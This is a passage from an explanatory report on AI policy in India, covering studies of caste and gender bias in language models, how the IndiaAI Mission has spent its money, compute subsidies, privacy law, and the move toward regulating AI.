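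*ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of stereotypes, may help explain why the hiring studies disagree. Some of its questions can't be answered from the text, and the correct response is that there isn't enough information. A positive score means that a model tends to rely on the stereotype. On these questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.41, a strong bias, when the text named people's castes. When the text contained enough information to answer, caste scores fell to between 0.07 and 0.14.

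A detailed résumé for a specific job is more like the second kind of question, because the model can use information other than the surname. Zaveri and Shah asked for candidates with similar qualifications for a role with "open ended requirements", which left more room for the name to matter. The Delhi recruiters showed a similar pattern, discriminating in jobs where qualifications did less to decide who was chosen. But Zaveri and Shah also tested older models, which could explain much of the difference.

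Outside hiring, the results are more consistent:

- In *FairI Tales* (2025), models judged Dalit and Chamar identities negatively and Brahmin identities positively. They were also biased against people from certain regions, such as Bihar and the north-east.
- Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-5 had to complete the sentence "The sewage cleaner is". It often chose "Dalit". For a clever person it overwhelmingly chose "Brahmin".
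- *ImplicitBBQ* also tested cues that only hint at identity. Caste bias averaged 0.60 in open-weight models, the highest of any category, compared with 0.23 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

*Sima AIunty* (2026) had models rate possible marriage partners for people from different castes. Matches within a caste generally scored highest, and Dalits scored lowest when the person choosing was upper-caste. These ratings may be predictions of what Indian families would say rather than the model's own judgments, but a matchmaking service that used them would still rank Dalit candidates last for upper-caste users.

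BharatGPT, a model built for India, also gave Dalit candidates lower ratings. This complicates the case for native data, because a model that learns Indian languages from text written by Indians can also learn caste hierarchy from it.

The India Forum argues that the systems Indian companies already use to rank applicants against past hires are more dangerous than anything a chatbot writes. "Opportunities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in India" described this mechanism in 2017. These studies were all laboratory tests and did not measure it in a working system.

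### Women's phones and men's software

The third risk was that AI would widen the gap between men and women. The authors' first reason was women's unequal access to phones. In rural India, 60% of internet access was by mobile phone, and a 2015 report by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, had found that women in South Asia were 38% less likely than men to own one. The authors suspected that social restrictions made women's real access even lower.

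The figure covers the whole region and is too old to describe India today. In 2021 Sambasivan and colleagues cited estimates that men made up 67% of India's internet users and that half the population, mostly women, rural people and indigenous communities, had no access.

They also found that a program trained on phone and survey data may draw conclusions about women from what men did or said. More phones would not necessarily solve this problem. Many women borrow a relative's phone, while many apps assume each phone number has only one user. In household surveys, men often answer for the women, and the surveyor records the answers as the women's own.

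Lending apps show how this can cost women money. Some judge borrowers by their phone habits, such as whether they call their parents every day or have more than 58 contacts. The people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed thought these apps were designed for middle-class men, although studies of small loans show that women repay reliably. Some women avoided the problem by borrowing in the name of a male relative, but their repayments then improved his record with the lender instead of their own.

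Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues' other reason was that men dominated India's software industry, so a mostly male group would build AI for everyone. They cited research from 2013 on the imbalance but didn't explain how it would affect the products. Sambasivan and colleagues give an example from the cities of Panchkula and Nagpur, which gave sanitation workers, many of them Dalits, tracking devices with cameras and microphones. Some women avoided using the toilet at work because they feared the camera. A team with more women might have foreseen this, but asking the workers might also have revealed the problem.

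Gender bias may now be a smaller problem than caste bias in the models themselves. In *ImplicitBBQ*'s tests of indirect cues, gender had the lowest bias of any category, near zero for several models, and caste had the highest. One would expect this pattern if developers mostly look for the biases that Western researchers study. The test misses some gender errors, including the translation mistakes that the authors found.

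### People who are unprofitable to serve

The last of the four risks came from the market. AI was expensive to develop, so the authors expected private companies to lead. Companies have no particular duty to serve people who bring in little money, which is why the authors doubted Google's interest in translating Tamil into Hindi. They also feared that online marketplaces run by AI could leave the poor worse off, and cited an essay about how companies such as Uber can use what they know about people against them.

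Neglect of the larger Indian languages now looks less likely than it did in 2017. Companies have a commercial reason to support them, since India is one of OpenAI's biggest markets. For its test of Indian culture, OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, so it was at least looking for their weaknesses. But a university group produced direct translation between Tamil and Hindi, which fits the authors' view that the market would leave gaps.

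A large market doesn't guarantee good service either. An *MIT Technology Review* investigation found widespread caste bias in ChatGPT and in Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

Income may now matter more than language. Ravindran and colleagues find that cheap AI spreads quickly in call centres and bookkeeping, while costlier tools for legal research and reading medical scans stay in cities and large organisations. One computer scientist told Sambasivan and colleagues that developers in India focused on "rich people problems like cardiac disease and cancer" and neglected tuberculosis.

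Their interviewees also described almost the opposite of neglect, saying that Indian and foreign developers treated poor Indians as "petri dishes" for intrusive or low-quality products, partly because regulation was weak and users had nowhere to complain.

Governments can exclude people too, but the paper's explanation does not apply to them, because a welfare office has a duty to serve people whether or not they are profitable. It can still fail them if its software relies on wrong records or requires a phone or document they don't have. During the pandemic, India made a contact-tracing app mandatory, and many of the interviewees argued that it left out hundreds of millions of people who lacked the necessary access.

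Automation can also make a mistake harder to correct. If a local official stops someone's benefits, that person at least knows whom to ask. When a central server decides, one researcher said, people "don't even know what has gone wrong" or where to go to fix it. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues did not discuss this danger, though they suggested using AI to streamline the supply of subsidised food, where a mistake could leave a family without enough to eat.

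### Would fairer models be enough?

Sambasivan and colleagues argue that making AI models fairer could amount to "window dressing" in India, because much of the unfairness arises before training and after deployment.

A standard fairness check compares a model's errors across groups. A lender might check whether its model wrongly rejects reliable women more often than reliable men, and adjust it until the rates match. This works only if the data include everyone affected, record them correctly and identify each person's group. All three conditions often fail in India, where people without internet access are missing from the data, records from a borrowed phone combine several people, and public data by caste or religion are often unavailable. The lender could equalise the error rates in its files and still treat women worse, because some of the reliable borrowers recorded as men are women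 who borrowed in a relative's name.

Police in eight Indian states used a facial recognition service built on a Western model. The service's developers had tried to correct the model's bias by retraining it on photographs of Indian film stars, but film stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned and conventionally attractive, so they don't represent the people the police are likely to scan.

Sambasivan and colleagues see a role for technical fixes. They suggest that Indian developers could learn from reservations, the constitutional quotas for disadvantaged groups in education, public jobs and legislatures. A shortlisting program could set aside places for these groups instead of only trying to ignore caste. But the team also wants affected communities to help design systems, and journalists, activists and researchers to have the means to challenge those systems.

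Sambasivan and her co-authors chose their interviewees for experience with marginalised communities or social justice. Such people are well placed to notice harm, but interviews with them can't show how common it is. The researchers all worked at Google, which gives some weight to their criticism of technology companies, since they were partly criticising their own industry.

The 2018 paper anticipated some of this. Its warnings about choosing the wrong tool and rushing into solutions go beyond adjusting models. They would have given an official good reason to ask whether a welfare office needed AI at all.

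The authors had much more faith in data, however, and mostly treated India's problem as a shortage that more records in better formats would solve. For healthcare, they wanted automated systems to deliver "authentic and accurate data, with minimal human intervention". Sambasivan and colleagues found that overworked field staff do make mistakes and sometimes invent answers, which is a reason to automate. But those workers may also know that the phone belongs to a woman's husband, or that a family has moved away for the harvest. A sensor or an app would not detect that it was recording the wrong person.

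## What obstacles did they see, what did they recommend, and what did India do?

Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues thought India had too little digital data, too few people with the right skills and not enough investment. They described poor infrastructure and bureaucracy as "traditional hurdles" that AI could help the country leapfrog, but didn't ask whether these would also slow AI down. For example, a diagnostic tool in a village clinic needs electricity and an internet connection, and a program that reads tax judgments needs courts to publish them.

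The paper is not quite consistent about talent and capital. It says that Indian technology startups have "access to talent, capital, and large markets", but it also names talent as one of their main problems and shows that AI had attracted little capital. In May 2017 India had about 300 startups focused on AI. Investors had put just over $100 million into them since 2014, compared with totals of more than $4 billion in the United States and $3 billion in China, whose population was about the same size as India's.

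### Investment since 2017

A single company can now raise more than that. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. Investment commitments from a February 2026 summit in New Delhi totalled about $250 billion, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. The Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) reports that Google is spending $15 billion on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam and Amazon $8.3 billion on a data centre in Maharashtra.

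The larger figures are hard to compare with the one from 2017 because they include money promised rather than spent, and money for foreign companies' data centres rather than for Indian startups. The Press Information Bureau also estimates that nearly 90% of India's more than 200,000 startups use AI "in some form", a much broader category than startups that focus on AI.

For many companies, the scarce item is now the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that trains and runs AI models. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reports waits of three to four months, long enough to set an engineering team's work back by a quarter of a year. Juspay, a payments company with money to spend, was told to expect its chips in three to six months.

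The 2018 paper does not mention computing power, perhaps because projects such as reading tax judgments needed little of it. By contrast, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) calls access to computing the major constraint. It describes India as "resource-imbalanced rather than resource-poor" because the country has chips, skills and capital but spreads them unevenly.

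### Thermometers and open data

The authors first recommended measuring the country better. They wrote that nobody could have built a car engine or an air conditioner without the thermometer, and that India likewise needed instruments for its own "vital statistics". They wanted government offices to prioritize five-star data. They also wanted open datasets on language, health, crops and marketplaces, and suggested that crowdsourcing and computer vision could help start them.

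India already had an open licence for non-sensitive government data, introduced in 2017, which is enough for one star. The main addition since then is AIKosh, the data platform of the IndiaAI Mission. By December 2025 it had about 5,500 datasets, 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, an average of fewer than five downloads per dataset. By February 2026 it held 7,541 datasets and 273 AI models from 20 sectors.

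The number of datasets also doesn't measure their quality. A scanned table and a database linked to other records each count as one dataset, though they are at opposite ends of the five-star scale. In *India's AI Strategy*, an essay for Carnegie India, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) still named the lack of structured data in Indian languages as an immediate problem.

### Who learns to build AI

The second recommendation was to train women, linguistic minorities and rural communities to build their own AI. This followed the "Gandhian" model, which the authors contrasted with a "Nehruvian" one, drawing on a 2002 article by A. Jain about elite and "subaltern" science in India. Under the Nehruvian model, a national laboratory might design an app that identifies crop diseases and send it out to villages. Under the Gandhian model, farmers and a nearby college would decide what the app should do, build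 it and fix it when it went wrong. The authors wanted both models, and they hoped India's open-source movement would produce shared AI libraries and standards that would make local projects cheaper.

The government has since taught many people the basics of AI. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a news agency report on a minister's reply to Parliament, says that more than 2.65 million people had completed a course called YUVA AI for All by July 2026. Another programme offers school pupils three 15-hour modules, which is enough time to learn what machine learning is but not how to maintain a translation system.

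More advanced training reaches far fewer people. The Mission had opened 27 data and AI laboratories, which had trained just over 2,500 students, and was working on another 188. It is putting laboratories in smaller cities, which fits the authors' wish to spread the work beyond a few places. The student total doesn't show how many were women, came from villages or spoke a minority language.

### Engineers and electricians

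The authors wrote that India would need both AI researchers and a large workforce trained to build applications with existing tools for vision and speech. They compared the two groups to electrical engineers and electricians, with AI as the new electricity. For the researchers, they recommended centres of excellence. They also wanted competitions, interesting datasets and an Indian equivalent of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, to attract young people. They hoped that building applications would employ some of the people who lost their jobs to automation.

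India has acted on most of this, at least formally. The government set up centres of excellence for healthcare, agriculture and sustainable cities, announced one for education, and has approved 58 more across the states and territories. According to ANI, the Mission's 12 hackathons and innovation challenges produced 62 prototypes and 20 working systems. The fellowships are well behind schedule. The Mission plans to support 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, but by July 2026, more than two years into a five-year programme, it had awarded only 686 fellowships, about 5% of the total.

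The closest thing to training for electricians is a vocational scheme that now includes AI among 31 new courses. It is less certain whether there will be good jobs at that level. In its 2018 strategy, NITI Aayog suggested that data annotation (labelling images and text for AI systems to learn from) could employ people displaced by automation. Aneja (2019), in *The Problem With India’s ‘AI for All’ Strategy*, a comment for the British think tank Chatham House, described annotation as part of a new class of low-skill, low-paid work. Aneja also doubted that a middle-aged worker with few skills could retrain fast enough for anything better. The authors' electricians would build things, so they would need more training than annotators and could probably expect better pay.

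### Startups and universities

The authors expected startups to find many of the uses for AI, and thought that working with universities would ease the startups' shortage of talent. They advised startups that could not take big risks to look for small savings in large industries. In manufacturing, for example, cutting wasted raw material by 5% could be worth a lot.

Language models are a good example of the link with universities, since Sarvam's founders came from AI4Bharat at IIT Madras and IIT Bombay leads BharatGen. The government has also become an investor and a customer. Free Press Journal reports that the government was set to take a 1 to 2% stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised computing. Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, reports a plan to approve a list of startups and companies that can bid for AI projects in central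 and state departments.

### NITI Aayog's strategy and its critics

NITI Aayog published its strategy in June 2018, four months after the conference. It chose five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. Only healthcare is also one of the paper's three main problems. NITI Aayog explained that it looked for sectors where AI could do most for society but private companies would not invest enough on their own. It gave the example of agriculture, which the paper barely discusses.

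The two documents overlap more on obstacles. NITI Aayog also listed a lack of expertise and usable data, along with high costs, weak privacy rules and too little collaboration. It proposed separate centres for basic research and for applications, shared computing facilities, and a national marketplace for data and models. Each basic research centre could have an ethics council, similar to the ethics review committees mentioned in the paper's last sentence.

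These similarities are not evidence of influence. The strategy's acknowledgements thank consultants, chip companies and several researchers, but none of the paper's four authors.

The two documents differ most in how they see India's position. NITI Aayog wanted India to use a "late-movers' advantage" by adapting technology from elsewhere, then offer its solutions to other developing countries. It called India an "ideal test-bed". In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, a response from the Centre for Internet and Society in India, Abraham, Hickok and colleagues objected that the country had no comprehensive privacy law, so Indians could become test subjects for technologies with unknown effects. They also criticised the strategy for recommending extensive surveillance in smart cities and for leaving out manufacturing, services and people with disabilities.

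Abraham and colleagues found that the strategy recognised bias in AI but did not deal with biased historical data in an Indian context. The 2018 paper at least addressed this in its paragraph on caste. Aneja's main criticism applies to both documents. Existing Indian datasets are fragmented, outdated and unrepresentative, and even a five-star table of hospital visits would omit everyone who never went to a hospital. Aneja argued that digitising more services would not fix this while most people get healthcare and work through informal channels that leave no record.

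### How the IndiaAI Mission spends its money

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years. The minister's reply to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, shows how the government planned to divide the money. Most of the money not listed in this table is for developing models and applications.

| Purpose | Budget (crore rupees) | Share of total |
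|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563 | 44% |
| Finance for startups | 1,943 | 19% |
| Skills | 883 | 9% |
| Datasets | 200 | 2% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20 | 0.2% |

Actual spending has been much slower. *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, shows that the Mission spent 19 crore in its first financial year. The government budgeted 2,000 crore for the second year but later cut its estimate to 800 crore, and it budgeted 1,000 crore for the third. If it spends the full 800 and 1,000 crore, it will have used about 18% of the five-year budget in three years.

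The Mission has made more than 38,000 GPUs available at 65 rupees an hour, which the government puts at nearly a third of the average price worldwide. In February 2026 it announced another 20,000, according to NeGD's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026), a release from the government's e-governance division. By July it had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models and supported 237 projects with 9.3 million hours of GPU time, enough to keep all 38,000 chips busy for only about ten days. Either most of the chips were idle or doing other work, or the figure leaves out some of the largest users.

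Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that additional funding should go to data. The price of computing falls every year without India's help, and a GPU bought now will be scrap within a decade. Data from people is getting scarcer, because machine-written text is filling the web and the last speakers of some languages are dying. Sahdev, a physicist, wants the government to pay people to record their languages, and to digitise court files, land records and old radio tapes. Kalyanakrishnan and his colleagues would probably have agreed, since their 2018 paper asked for better data throughout and never for chips.

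The government's Press Information Bureau replies that in many countries a few corporations control advanced AI infrastructure and so shape who can innovate. Digital India, a government website, adds that one country makes most GPUs, so supply is a risk as well as price.

Sahdev is right that 2% is a small share for data, but equal budgets would make little sense because recording speech costs much less than training a large model. The argument about falling prices looks weaker after the shortages of October 2026, since a startup that waits four months for a chip doesn't benefit from a cheaper one in 2030. Private providers supply the GPUs and the Mission mostly subsidises the rent, so the providers bear much of the loss as the GPUs age. Sahdev writes as if the government had bought them.

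The government's case has a weakness too, because a programme meant to widen access has so far given most of its help to a small group. Takshashila Institution found that more than 85% of the computing subsidy had gone to developing Indian generative models, and it names only seven projects, including Sarvam and BharatGen. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that developers of such models pay nothing for computing, while other users get 40% off. Yet most applicants want to run or adapt existing models. An Indian consultant told Business Standard (2026) that over 60% of the startups asking for access wanted GPUs for running models.

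### Privacy and the right to information

Kalyanakrishnan et al. end the paper by recommending safety and quality standards, laws on data security, privacy and liability, and ethics review committees. Of these, India has made the most progress on privacy. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, and the government issued detailed rules in November 2025 that gave organisations 18 months to meet most of their duties. The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves. Mohanty and Sahu think this exemption may let developers train AI on such data.

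The Act also changed the Right to Information Act, which the authors had praised. Previously, officials could withhold personal information if it had no connection with public activity or if releasing it would invade someone's privacy without good reason, unless a larger public interest justified its release. Now they can withhold information simply because it is personal, although a separate clause still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm.

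The accountability that Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues wanted can require personal data. For example, a campaigner needs the names of the families on a shop's list to check whether it gave them subsidised food. The researchers asked for both open records and privacy laws, but didn't discuss how the two might conflict.

### From guidelines towards an AI law

The government released its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) describes them as seven principles and recommendations in six areas. In December 2025 the government told Parliament that existing laws and sector regulators could deal with many of the risks, and that India did not need an overarching AI law at that stage.

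In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first global AI summit in the Global South. Its agenda covered access as much as safety. One working group, which India chaired with Egypt and Kenya, discussed how to make computing power and data affordable for poorer countries.

The government changed its position on an AI law later that year. In July its top technology official, S. Krishnan, said India might need one after all (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 8 October the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the "time has come" to regulate AI (Business Today, 2026, *‘Time has come’*) and promised a consultation paper within 30 days. He wanted a "techno-legal" approach, which combines legal rules with technical solutions, and gave industry a large role in carrying it out.

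The consultation paper had still not appeared by 6 December. The technology ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Aryan lists safety, retraining and inclusion among the consultation's topics, but not liability. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues had asked for rules on liability in 2017, and Mohanty and Sahu did so again in 2024.
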